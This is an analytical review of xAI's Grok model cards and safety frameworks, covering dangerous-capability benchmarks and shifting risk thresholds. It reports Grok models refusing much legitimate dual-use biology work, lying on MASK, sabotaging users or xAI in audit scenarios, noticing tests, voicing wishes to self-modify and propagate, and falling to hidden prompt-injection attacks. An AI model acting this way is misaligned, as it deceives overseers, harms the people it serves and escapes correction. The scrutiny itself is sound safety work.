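SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, reports in its post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 experts drew the questions from their own laboratory work and that the developers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. xAI used only the text questions, so Grok 4's score of 0.60 through the API corresponds to about 61 correct answers, and its 0.71 on the web to about 72.

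The human figure of 22.1 percent comes from specialists who answered questions in their own fields, some of which included images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that they had internet access. xAI gives no expert score for the text questions alone, so the comparison with Grok 4 is only approximate. xAI calls Grok 4's performance "superhuman", but the answer key is the consensus of several virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding that consensus. Grok 4 beat individual specialists at predicting what a group of them would agree on, which is still very useful to someone stuck on a laboratory problem.

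OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test, including images, so the 0.60 does not show that Grok 4 knew more virology than o3.

xAI doesn't explain why the web version did eleven points better than the API on this test. API customers write their own system prompts, while the web version comes with xAI's, and the web version may also have been able to search during the test. Chance could account for much of the gap, because with 101 questions the margin of error on each score is nine or ten points. On BioLP-Bench the web version did slightly worse.

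*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a secret string. Grok 4 scored 0.43, or about 17 of the 40. Its attempts were "unguided", so it got no hints about the intermediate steps and no credit for partial success. It did much better than the best model in 2024, which solved seven tasks (17.5 percent). But the tasks vary widely in difficulty. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest, and no model in 2024 solved one that had taken people more than 11 minutes. xAI doesn't say which tasks Grok 4 solved, though a list of them would be more informative than the total.

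### Why xAI judged the risk low

xAI concludes that Grok 4 presents "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". It reaches the first half of that conclusion differently for hacking and for biology. On hacking it argues mainly from lack of ability. Grok 4 cannot carry out a whole attack as well as a human professional, so xAI considers its refusal policy sufficient and did not add a filter. On biology xAI cannot argue this way, having just reported that the model outperforms experts. The risk is low only if the safeguards work.

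The table shows which scores depend on them. The counts assume that xAI ran each full set of questions once.

| Test | API | Web | Meaning of the API score | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.00 | 0.00 | At most 9 answers if there were 2,000 queries | System prompt on |
| User jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.01 | As above | System prompt on |
| System jailbreak | 0.01 | – | 10 to 29 answers in 2,000 | System prompt on |
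| AgentHarm | 0.14 | – | About one malicious task in seven | System prompt on |
| AgentDojo | 0.02 | – | About 13 of 629 attacks succeeded | System prompt on |
| MASK | 0.43 | – | Lies on about 430 of 1,000 questions | System prompt on |
| Political bias | 0.36 | – | Average on a scale from 0 to 1 | System prompt on |
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | – | Accuracy falls by 7 percent in relative terms | System prompt on |
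| MakeMeSay | 0.12 | – | Wins about one game in eight | Off |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.47 | 0.44 | Experts: 0.38 | Off |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.60 | 0.71 | About 61 of 101 text questions | Off |
| WMDP biology | 0.87 | 0.88 | Experts: 0.61 | Off |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.83 | 0.85 | Experts: 0.43 | Off |
| WMDP hacking | 0.79 | – | No human baseline | Off |
| CyBench | 0.43 | – | About 17 of 40 tasks | Off |

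xAI reports that the system prompt made Grok 4 refuse "far more" harmful requests and "sharply" reduced lying and political bias, but it gives only the scores with the prompt. Without the other half, readers can't tell how much the training contributes and how much would disappear if someone removed or changed the prompt. xAI does not print the prompt in the card, and it describes the repository it links to as covering consumer products, whereas most of these scores are for the API. It also doesn't say whether the input filters were running during the refusal tests.

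The argument on biology is weakest on the filters. SecureBio notes that every technique in its test is a standard method that laboratories use daily for beneficial research, so an attacker who hides their purpose can ask about them without giving the model a reason to refuse. Only the filter could stop that attacker, and the Grok 4 card reports no test of it. When xAI first published such a test, for a newer filter on Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3 percent of direct requests for restricted biology and 20 percent of those with an added prompt injection. The low-risk judgement for Grok 4 may still have been right in August 2025, but it depends most on how well the filter worked.

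### What xAI left out

xAI did not test whether Grok 4 could help with radiological or nuclear weapons, and it explains why. Governments restrict the relevant information, so the model is less likely to have learned it, and they closely monitor nuclear materials. The system prompt also covers such requests. This is a reasonable case for nuclear weapons, where getting the material is a major obstacle. It is weaker for radiological weapons, which can use radioactive sources from hospitals or industry. A short quiz would have checked the claim about the model's knowledge at little cost.

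xAI cites "third-party testing" for its claim that Grok 4 is a worse hacker than a human professional, but it does not name the testers, describe their method or give their results. This is a serious gap, because the claim is xAI's reason for not adding a hacking filter. SecureBio disclosed much more about its April 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It published the dates of its access, stated that OpenAI had turned off the biology filter, and reported a score of 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3, on the full virology test from at least ten runs.

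xAI illustrates the risk of loss of control with a rogue AI that copies its own weights out of the company, for which it would need to manipulate people and hack systems. The hacking and persuasion tests bear on that, but xAI did not test for sabotage, meaning whether a model secretly spoils its work or disables monitoring. Nor did it test whether Grok 4 could do AI research on its own, which could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. It names power-seeking as a tendency it wants to reduce and then doesn't measure it. For none of these does it give a reason. The evidence on Grok 4's own inclinations comes down to lying, sycophancy and political bias, and a model that lies in 43 percent of the test cases is not obviously one to trust.

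The card gives exact numbers of questions only for MASK and CyBench, and no margins of error. The missing margins matter most for small tests. Grok 4 solved 17 of the 40 CyBench tasks, so the margin of error on its score is about 0.15 in either direction, and a later model that scored 0.50 might be no better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same month, gives the size of its biology tests (350 virology questions and 108 questions on laboratory protocols) and includes a baseline from 19 scientists with doctorates.

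The Grok 4 model card covers training data in one short paragraph, which lists four sources (the public internet, third parties, users or contractors, and xAI itself). xAI says it removed duplicates and filtered the data for quality and safety. It doesn't say whether it removed dangerous biology content, a safeguard that jailbreaks couldn't bypass, or whether it excluded benchmark questions. MASK has 1,000 public questions, and a model trained on them could get an inflated score. MASK also has 500 private questions for detecting this, but xAI reports no result on those.

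xAI also gives no account of the decision to release Grok 4. A reader cannot learn who made it, which of these results they had seen, or what score would have made them wait.

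## How the model cards changed from Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.7

xAI followed the pattern of the Grok 4 card for Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Each of those cards has six to eight pages, nearly all about safety. The Grok 4.5 card of July 2026 broke the pattern. Even its first version has 22 pages, with about ten on coding, office work and other capabilities and about eight on safety.

The table compares the cards. Page totals include references. The count of safety results includes every separate score in a card's safety sections, except that a test xAI ran on two modes of the same model counts only once. The Grok 4 card has 15 results by this count.

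| Card | Pages | Share on safety | Safety results | Safety tests added | Safety tests dropped | Third parties named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 7 | Nearly all | 15 | None | Separate scores for the web version | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 6 | Nearly all | 21 | Input filter; ProtocolQA, FigQA and CloningScenarios (biology) | Political bias | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 8 | Nearly all | 25 | Alignment audit; overconfidence; second sycophancy test | Input filter; BioLP-Bench | None, though unnamed outsiders tested it |
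| Grok 4.5, 14 July | 22 | About a third | 19 | Self-harm; child safety; weapons refusals; CyberGym and HackerBench (hacking); political bias in a new form | AgentHarm; AgentDojo; alignment audit; overconfidence; MakeMeSay; CyBench | Datacurve, Artificial Analysis and Cursor, for capabilities only |
| Grok 4.5, 20 July | 28 | Under a third | 19 | None | None | Mercor added, for capabilities only |
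| Grok 4.6 | 41 | About a quarter | 25 | StrongREJECT and long jailbreaks; CVE-Bench and SecureCodeReview (hacking); BioUseBench and a second virology test | Political bias | 14 companies, one of them for a safety test |
| Grok 4.7 | No card found | – | – | – | – | – |

xAI's later model cards still cover safety at length, even though it takes up a shrinking share of them. The Grok 4.6 card has eleven pages on safety, more than the Grok 4 Fast, 4.1 or 4.20 card has in total, and as many safety results as the Grok 4.20 card. Some of the new tests also fill gaps. xAI now reports how its models respond to people in crisis, which it had not done when Barak complained about suicide advice. It also reports how often they refuse harmless hacking tasks, so a model can no longer get a perfect safety score on hacking by refusing everything.

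The later cards explain less. Their pages are mostly white space, and a typical biology test gets two sentences and a number. In the 4.1 and 4.20 cards, xAI printed Grok 4's scores and those of human experts beside the new model's, but it left both out of the biology sections of the 4.5 and 4.6 cards. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent on the virology test, about three times the experts' score, but the biology section of its card doesn't include that comparison.

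xAI's description of its filters has also become vaguer. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI wrote that its filters against chemical and biological weapons "remain deployed across all product surfaces". Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters, and Grok 4.6 has them "on some deployment surfaces". xAI doesn't list those products. It measured Grok 4.5's weapons refusals with every safeguard on, so a customer using the model without the filters can't assume the same results.

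### From safety report to product guide

xAI opened the Grok 4.20 card by saying it would "assess the safety profile" of the model. Three months later, in the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI wrote that the card's primary purpose was to detail capabilities "to inform where this model is most useful". The Grok 4.6 card has almost the same sentence. The stated purpose therefore changed with the new model family, which xAI developed with Cursor and first sold to programmers.

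A model card can reasonably cover capabilities as well as safety. Anthropic's cards do, and a bank choosing a model needs both kinds of information. But a card's purpose affects what it includes. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI explained that it published information about its models "to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI", and it linked to its system prompts. The later cards include neither the explanation nor the link.

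xAI's use of outside testers has changed in the same way. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name. Thirteen are credited for capability tests, such as drawing machine parts or doing legal work. The other, Scale AI, tested whether the model refuses requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI also gave unnamed third parties a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions, and reports that they "corroborated" its own findings on hacking. It had also used unnamed testers for Grok 4.20, one set to probe refusals and another to look for deception and scheming, but it published none of their findings. Readers can check the outside evidence on Grok's legal work much more easily than that on its tendency to deceive.

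### Automated AI research as a selling point

The Grok 4 card had no test of whether the model could do AI research. The 4.5 and 4.6 cards have such tests, in a chapter called "R&D enablement" that comes well before the safety chapters. The tests measure how well Grok can automate parts of "training and evaluating new versions of itself".

The main test has 29 tasks from the daily work of xAI's engineers, such as repairing the systems that train large models or finding cases where a model in training has learned to cheat its grader. Grok 4.3 scored 40.6 percent, Grok 4.5 scored 57.1 and Grok 4.6 scored 61.1, ahead of the OpenAI and Anthropic models that xAI tested. Two of the OpenAI models refused one or two tasks each. xAI left those tasks out of those models' scores and mentioned the refusals in a footnote.

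xAI also describes a real use. It told an earlier checkpoint of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat service faster. In five hours the model worked through 297 ideas, discarded those that brought no measurable gain and proposed seven changes to the code. Three of the changes are now in use. Together they speed up the reading of prompts by 3.1 percent and the writing of answers by 1.5 percent. These are small gains, but the model was improving the software that runs it, with little human help during the search.

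In the 4.6 card, xAI presents this as a benefit, saying that better models help build better models, which will then improve at engineering and everything else. The same loop worries safety researchers, because models could improve faster than people can test them. xAI doesn't list automated AI research as a risk in any of its cards. It isn't among the seven safety domains xAI names for Grok 4.6, and xAI gives no score at which it would slow down or add a safeguard. Some of the 29 tasks do help safety, since an agent that catches cheating in training is useful to the people supervising that training. But the single combined score doesn't show whether the model is better at catching cheating or at building its successor.

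The Grok 4.20 card comes closest to addressing self-modification. In an open-ended part of its audit, xAI asked the model what it would do without duties or constraints, and the model expressed a wish to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate. The answer is weak evidence of what the model would do, but xAI considered it worth publishing under "loss of control", so the company has a reason to assess, in the same chapter, how well the model can modify itself.

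### Tests that disappeared after bad results

The Grok 4 Fast card shows more political bias than Grok 4 had on xAI's own test, a result xAI did not discuss. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more bias, Grok 4 had scored 0.36. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 with reasoning on and 0.89 with it off. An average of 0.79 means the grader found "significant" bias in at least 58 percent of the question pairs. Yet xAI wrote in the same card that it had implemented safeguards to improve the model's political objectivity.

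The test is missing from the next two cards. It returns in the 4.5 card as "Epistemic Bias", with a score of 20.4 percent. This version also counts opinions given where the model should stay neutral, and xAI reports a rate instead of an average, so readers can't tell from the new score whether the problem improved. The 4.6 card has no bias test, although its chapter on behaviour still mentions "neutrality" at the start.

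The pattern matters more for agents. On AgentHarm, which tests openly malicious tasks, the Grok 4.20 card reports a score of 0.30, compared with 0.14 for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads, attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4 and, for Grok 4.1, 5 percent with reasoning and 1 percent without. These changes are easy to miss because the table with these two results is the only one in the card that leaves out older models' scores. xAI wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, the same words it had used for Grok 4.1, and did not comment on the AgentDojo result.

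Neither test is in the 4.5 or 4.6 card. xAI sells these models as agents that edit files and run commands on a customer's computer, and a coding agent constantly reads text written by strangers. It would be alarming if a third of hidden attacks succeeded in such a product. xAI may have fixed the weakness in the new model family, but it has published no result showing this. HackerBench and the new tests of long jailbreaks cover users with bad intentions, not honest users whose agents read a file containing a hidden attack.

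The most valuable test that xAI dropped is probably the alignment audit of Grok 4.20. xAI's staff wrote short starting scenarios, and a tool based on Petri 2.0, Anthropic's program for automated audits, turned them into detailed situations that put the model under pressure. Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14 percent of the relevant sabotage scenarios and against xAI in 4 percent, compared with 23 and 12 percent for Grok 4. xAI said this happened occasionally, when the model had a lot of freedom and saw evidence of terrible wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village. Grok 4.20 did clearly worse than earlier models when the system prompt encouraged misuse, cooperating in 32 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4 and 20 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed this to the model's improved obedience to system prompts, which business customers can write.

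Scenarios like these are artificial, and xAI acknowledges that the model sometimes seemed to notice. It mentioned being tested in 9 percent of the audits and may have suspected it in others without saying so. Even so, no other xAI card includes a test of whether the model sabotages the people it works for. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI promises to measure tendencies that could make loss of control more likely, such as deception and sycophancy. The 4.6 card covers those two and little else on the subject. The criticism that xAI's documentation is thin is therefore fair for loss of control and for attacks on agents, where the April card was much stronger than either of the next two.

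### When two scores can be compared

Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases on MASK, and the figure for Grok 4.6 is 1.90 percent. The two scores come from different tests, so they don't show that xAI has almost eliminated lying.

| Model | Dishonesty | Test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK | System prompt tells the model to be honest |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Coding model |
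| Grok 4 Fast | 47%; 63% without reasoning | MASK | No honesty instruction; with one, 21% and 54% |
| Grok 4.1 | 49%; 46% without reasoning | MASK | Production system prompt; model trained to be honest |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | "Modified" MASK | Change not explained |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | Obvious role-play no longer counts as lying |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | As for Grok 4.5 |

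xAI explains in a footnote that MASK-Rectified leaves out responses in which the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. There is a good argument for this, since a villain's speech written on request isn't meant to deceive anyone. But many tasks in the original MASK benchmark, such as writing a press statement, give the model a role, and a false press statement would still mislead the public even if the user told the model to act as a spokesperson. The number of such cases xAI now excludes depends on what its grader counts as obvious role-play, and xAI doesn't report that number.

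The questions may also differ. xAI describes the new set as "derived from MASK", which has 1,000 public questions. A rate of 0.67 percent would mean 6.7 lies in 1,000 answers, so xAI either used a different number of questions or averaged several runs.

The effect of the honesty instruction on Grok 4 Fast shows that test conditions can matter as much as scoring. Grok 4 had such an instruction and Grok 4 Fast normally did not, so the increase from 43 to 47 percent doesn't show that the newer model was inherently less honest.

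The best way to check whether scores from an old test and a new one are comparable is to run an old model on the new test. For Grok 4.20, xAI prints Grok 4's result beside the new one and concludes that the newer model is "significantly more honest", but the result for Grok 4 is 0.43, exactly what it was in August 2025. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's score, or xAI copied the old figure and compared results from two different tests. MASK-Rectified has no score for any model older than Grok 4.5. xAI could solve this by running Grok 4 or Grok 4.20 on the new version once. Until then, MASK scores can't show how much more honest Grok has become since 2025. The only close comparison among the latest scores is between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and Grok 4.6 was more dishonest.

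The same checks help with other tests. Grok 4's virology score is 0.60 in the 4.1 card and 0.55 in the 4.20 card. xAI specified in the 4.1 card that it had used only the text questions, but did not specify this in the 4.20 card, so the lower figure probably includes the questions with images. ProtocolQA was a multiple-choice test until April 2026 and has required written answers since July. The units of the sycophancy scores look doubtful. Older cards give fractions such as 0.07 and 0.04, while the newest give 0.01 percent for Grok 4.5 and 0.04 percent for Grok 4.6. Measuring a change of 0.01 percent would take several thousand questions, so these may be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, in which case the real figures are 1 and 4 percent.

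The coding chapter of the Grok 4.5 card has a second honesty test, FalseClaimBench, which measures a kind of honesty the first test can miss. It compares what the agent reports having done with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The other 16 percent may be mistakes rather than lies, but this result is more useful than the first test's to someone who relies on the agent's word that it has fixed a security hole. xAI did not repeat the test for Grok 4.6.

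### What got better and worse from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are the easiest pair to compare. xAI prints their scores side by side, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, meaning the same model with additional training.

| Result | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks that succeed | 0.73% | 0.04% | Better |
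| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% | Better |
| Risky hacking requests answered (HackerBench) | 7.8% | 6.9% | Better |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100% | Better |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100% | Better |
| Radiological and nuclear requests refused | 97.9% | 97.9% | Same |
| Child safety requests answered | 0.00% | 0.00% | Same |
| StrongREJECT requests answered | 1.5% | 3.9% | Worse |
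| Failures on self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% | Worse |
| Dishonesty (MASK-Rectified) | 0.67% | 1.90% | Worse |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% | Worse |
| Answers with unsupported claims | 0.98% | 1.7% | Worse |

Results improved on most of the refusal tests and got worse on all three tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably" but does not comment on the truthfulness and sycophancy results. The rates are still low, and without the number of questions it is hard to say which changes are real. If there were 1,000 self-harm conversations, for example, the failures rose from five to about eight, which could easily be chance. The rise in the chemistry score from 96.7 to 100 percent could also come from a single answer, because a model that refuses 29 of 30 requests scores 96.7 percent.

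Results improved on xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, but compliance more than doubled on StrongREJECT, and the StrongREJECT result is probably more reliable. xAI updates its standard set continuously, and the 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 comes from the July card, so Grok 4.6 may have faced different attacks. xAI can also train a model against attacks it already knows. StrongREJECT is a public set of forbidden requests, which is harder for a developer to adjust.

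xAI wrote HackerBench itself too, and there Grok beats every rival by a wide margin: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 35.7 percent of the risky requests and Opus 4.8 answered 22.8 percent. Each company draws the line between acceptable and risky security work in a different place. xAI drew the line for this test and built its safeguards to match, so the result mainly shows that Grok follows xAI's policy better than other companies' models do. That is still worth knowing, particularly as Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks.

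xAI gives no refusal rate for harmless biology requests, although in its own post on biological research SpaceXAI rates the risk of refusing routine and helpful work as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". The hardest questions in BioUseBench, a benchmark new in the 4.6 card, are not malicious but could help someone develop a weapon. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7 percent of them, up from 83.3 percent. This lowers the risk of misuse but also means that nine in ten honest researchers with such a question get no answer. xAI reports only the refusals, so the card doesn't show how much legitimate work they block.

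### Corrections and unmarked changes

The Grok 4.6 card is the only one with a changelog. The entry for 17 August lists corrections to four results: HackerBench, self-harm, MASK and "LAB". "LAB" is ambiguous because the card uses that abbreviation for a test of legal work but also contains a biology test called LAB-Bench. The entry also lists new results for designing mechanical parts and for a web research test, a harder version of a programming test, and clearer wording.

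At least three of the four corrected tests are safety tests, and two of these, self-harm and MASK, are among those on which Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5. The changelog doesn't list the old values beside the new ones, which would have taken one line per test, so readers who didn't save the first version can't tell whether the corrections made Grok 4.6 look safer or less safe.

Readers have to compare the two versions of the Grok 4.5 model card page by page to see what changed. The model's own safety scores stayed the same, but xAI changed what some of the scores mean and added six pages, mostly on engineering.

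The largest change was to the results for CyberGym, in which an agent reproduces known software flaws and builds working attacks. In the version of 14 July, Grok 4.5 led with 80.4 percent, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 73.7 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 0.0 because, according to a footnote, Anthropic's models had refused to take part. The test was supposed to measure ability, but xAI had tested its own model without safeguards and Anthropic's with them. In the revision of 20 July, SpaceXAI rightly replaced its rivals' scores with those from their own system cards. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared above Grok 4.5, which fell to third.

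The revision also reversed a statement about test conditions. In the first version, xAI wrote that it had run the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry with the safeguards used for release, but in the second it wrote that it had run the biology and chemistry tests without safeguards. The scores, 90.9 and 87.3 percent, are the same in both. The first description was probably wrong, since measuring dangerous knowledge makes little sense if the model may refuse to show it. If the second was wrong, the scores understate the model's dangerous knowledge.

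On HackerBench, xAI renamed "Harmful Compliance" to "Harmful/Dual-Use Compliance" and left the score at 7.8 percent. The new label covers a broader group of requests, including some from people with no bad intentions, so the figure sounds less worrying. One chart in the coding chapter labeled the score of another company's model, GLM 5.2, as Grok 4.3's.

In the 4.6 card, xAI restored Grok 4.5's original score on the web research test DeepSearchQA, which suggests that the lower score in the revision was a copying error. xAI also changed Grok 4.5's CyberGym score from 80.4 to 79.0 percent and GPT-5.5's from 73.7 to 81.8 percent, without explanation.

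xAI reuses text from card to card, and the text doesn't always fit the new results. In the 4.20 card it writes that the model performs worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test about copying genes, but the table on the previous page gives the model 0.67 and humans 0.60. The sentence comes from the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true. In the 4.1 card itself, xAI reports that training reduced sycophancy, beside a table in which the rate has risen from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19. The claim could be true in comparison with an untrained version of Grok 4.1, but xAI gives no score for one. Where the text and the table disagree, the table is the safer source, and anyone quoting a figure should give the date of the version it comes from.

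### What xAI has published about Grok 4.7

For Grok 4.7, only the launch announcement is available for comparison, because it doesn't link to the model card that Cursor mentions. SpaceXAI writes that the model has "an entirely new safeguard stack" and is the strongest it has tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance, but gives no figures for either. The announcement does report that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3 percent of risky requests on HackerBench, compared with 6.9 percent for Grok 4.6. These scores may not be comparable, because xAI used version 0.3 of the test for Grok 4.7 and version 0.2 for Grok 4.6, and it doesn't say what changed.

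The Grok 4.7 announcement has no results on self-harm, lying, sycophancy or StrongREJECT, the areas where Grok 4.6's results had worsened. The Grok 4.6 scores can't be used instead, because Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, longer training and different safeguards.

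## Checking the cards against xAI's own risk thresholds

A reader can't judge from a score of 67 percent on a virology test alone whether xAI should have released the model. The company's safety framework should make that judgment possible by setting in advance which results would be too dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. It defines a capability threshold as the level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

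To check a card, a reader needs the version of the framework in force on the card's date, because xAI has rewritten the text several times. The reader then finds the limit and the exact quantity it applies to, and looks in the card for the same quantity, measured under the same conditions. A limit on the product as customers use it, with its filters and system prompt, is of little use for judging a score from a test without them. Finally, the reader checks what xAI promised to do if a result exceeded the limit.

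The cards are little help in checking Grok models against xAI's own risk thresholds. In the Grok 4 card, xAI cites the RMF but never compares a result with any of the framework's limits. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI cites the FAIF but gives it the older framework's title in the reference list.

### The draft of February 2025

xAI (2025) published its first framework on 10 February, as an eight-page draft. It listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with a threshold of "X%" for each and an example in brackets, and left the real numbers to a later version. The table sets the examples beside the scores xAI later reported with safeguards off.

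| Test | Example limit in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% (experts) | 60% (text questions only) | 67.4% |
| WMDP biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% | 90.0% |
| WMDP hacking | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% | 90.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 47% | – |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (experts) | 76% | 79.6% (written answers) |
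| CyBench | 30% | 35% (best model of 2024) | 43% | – |

Every example limit is lower than a score that people or older models had already reached. This makes sense only if xAI meant the limits for a model with its safeguards on, which would score low because it would refuse to answer. The draft doesn't specify the test conditions, but xAI wrote in it that safeguards are "adequate only if" the results stay within the thresholds, which supports this reading. Grok 4's scores in the table therefore don't show that it would have failed.

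For loss of control, the draft gave a lying rate of less than 50 percent on the MASK benchmark as an example limit. It also included four limits on a model's apparent values, such as how strongly its preferences correlate with gaining power. xAI reported no results for those four in the Grok 4, Grok 4.20 or Grok 4.6 card.

xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. xAI (2025) issued a second draft on 20 February, but its main change was a new exception that let Grok answer dangerous requests if the information was easy to find, for example through an internet search. The second draft repeated the three-month promise. The final RMF is dated 20 August, 102 days after the first deadline and exactly three months late even if the clock starts with the second draft.

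Grok 4 came out during that delay, and no xAI framework applied to it. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development", and xAI has since said that Grok 4's training began around September 2024. If xAI had kept its promise, it could have had a final framework two months before the launch.

### Two limits, then none

In the final RMF, xAI (2025) kept most of the draft's tests of dangerous knowledge but removed all their example limits. It set two numerical limits, which it called "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". The first is an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries from an internal set that xAI developed with SecureBio. The second is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. The word "deployment" suggests that xAI applies both limits to the model with its safeguards on, but the RMF doesn't specify this, or whether the first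 limit also applies under jailbreaks.

xAI also dropped the sentence that made safeguards adequate only within the thresholds. It wrote instead that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release, and that the safeguards it used "may depend" on test results. Other promises became weaker too. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, while in the RMF it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted. One change went the other way. Both texts allow for a release whose benefits outweigh a bad test result, but where the draft's example was a model with high hacking risk that might be worth releasing "overall", the RMF's example limits the release to certain trusted parties.

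The first FAIF, of 30 December 2025, kept both limits and added no others, although in August xAI had planned to add more. It did add procedures for reviewing test results and safeguards before deployment, checking models for risks such as evading oversight before using them widely inside the company, and monitoring for breaches of thresholds. It also adopted California's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, whereas the RMF had focused on more than 100 deaths. The $1 billion damage threshold stayed the same.

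xAI then rewrote the FAIF with effect from 30 June 2026. The new version has no numerical limit and doesn't name a single benchmark. xAI refers in it to "risk tiers" and to deciding whether "a threshold has been reached", but doesn't state any tier or threshold. It also removed the list of critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, which had told readers what the filters should block.

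In other respects the new text is stronger. It adds harmful manipulation as a separate risk and requires a full assessment of xAI's frontier models at least once a year. In December xAI wrote that its models were below the level of a human professional at hacking, but by June it considered frontier models good enough to give attackers "meaningful uplift". Most importantly, xAI now promises to develop or release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

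| Version | Numerical limits | Safeguards during the test | If a result is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, February 2025 | Examples only: six for dangerous capabilities, one for MASK, four for values | Apparently on | Safeguards count as inadequate, but benefits may outweigh the risk |
| RMF, August 2025 | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 on MASK | Not stated, probably on | No set response; xAI balances various factors |
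| FAIF, December 2025 | The same two | Not stated, probably on | No set response, but alerts and a review before deployment |
| FAIF, June 2026 | None | – | No release unless xAI finds the risk acceptable |

The 2025 frameworks set limits but no fixed consequence for crossing them. The 2026 framework sets a consequence, but outsiders can't tell what result would trigger it.

### Grok 4 and the limit on lying

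Grok 4's dishonesty rate on MASK was 0.43, below the limit of 0.50 in the RMF, which has the same date as the card. The margin of error is about three percentage points, too small to explain the gap. The score includes the effect of the honesty instruction in the system prompt. That is fair if the limit applies to the deployed system, but the pass holds only while the instruction remains in the prompt.

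Other models did worse. Grok 4.1 scored 49 percent with reasoning on, which is too close to the limit to tell whether its true rate is above or below it. Two models exceeded the limit, and xAI published both of their cards within a month of setting it. Grok Code Fast 1, whose card came out six days after the RMF, scored 71.9 percent. Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit only with reasoning off, scoring 63 percent, and still 54 percent when xAI told it to be honest.

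xAI explained in the Grok Code Fast 1 card that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and that the MASK result therefore raised no serious concerns. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses AI companies' safety practices, rejects this in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). He points out that the limit has no exception for a model's purpose or abilities, and that xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. xAI could have answered that the RMF lets it balance various factors. But if that clause covers a result more than 20 points over the limit, it is hard to see what the limit rules out.

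Passing MASK would not show much about control either. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. This measures whether the model will lie to please whoever gave it the role, whereas the danger in loss of control is that a model with its own goals might behave well until it had the chance to pursue them. Stein-Perlman argues that such a model could pass, either because it is honest in most situations or because it notices the test. xAI admits in the RMF that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

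He also considers 50 percent far too high. The limit is looser than it sounds because evasive answers count as neither honest nor dishonest, so a model could lie 49 percent of the time, tell the truth 20 percent of the time and still meet it. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in 14 percent, and the rest of its answers were evasions and similar responses.

MASK has some value as a safety test because people who supervise an AI system partly depend on its own reports, and a system that lies readily under mild pressure is harder to supervise. A high score is therefore a reason for concern, but a low score is weak evidence of safety. xAI's later sabotage audit is more relevant to control, but xAI has never published a limit for it.

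### The other limit in the RMF

Readers can't check whether Grok 4 meets xAI's limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry queries, because the card's near-zero answer rates come from a different set of requests, which state a criminal purpose. A restricted query can be an ordinary technical question, such as one about growing a virus in animal cells. Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI did not report whether it had met this limit.

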